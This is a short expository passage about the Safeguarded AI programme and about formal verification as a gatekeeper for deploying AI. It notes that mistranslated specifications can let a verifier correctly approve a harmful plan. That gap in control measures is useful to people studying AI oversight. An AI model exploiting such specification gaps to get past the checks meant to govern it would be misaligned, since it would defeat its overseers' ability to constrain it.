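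By May 2026, the programme had moved £18 million from training models to building tools. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, writes that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the first applications would be in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because people have already defined many of the variables that matter in a firewall, such as which connections to allow. Success there would show that proofs can scale, but it would be weak evidence that anyone can specify variables like happiness or consent.

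Ammann expects that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal specifications usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning. If a heating company asks for a guarantee that its customers will stay warm, and the translation requires an average temperature of at least 18 degrees, the verifier will correctly approve the plan that leaves ten homes at 10.1 degrees.
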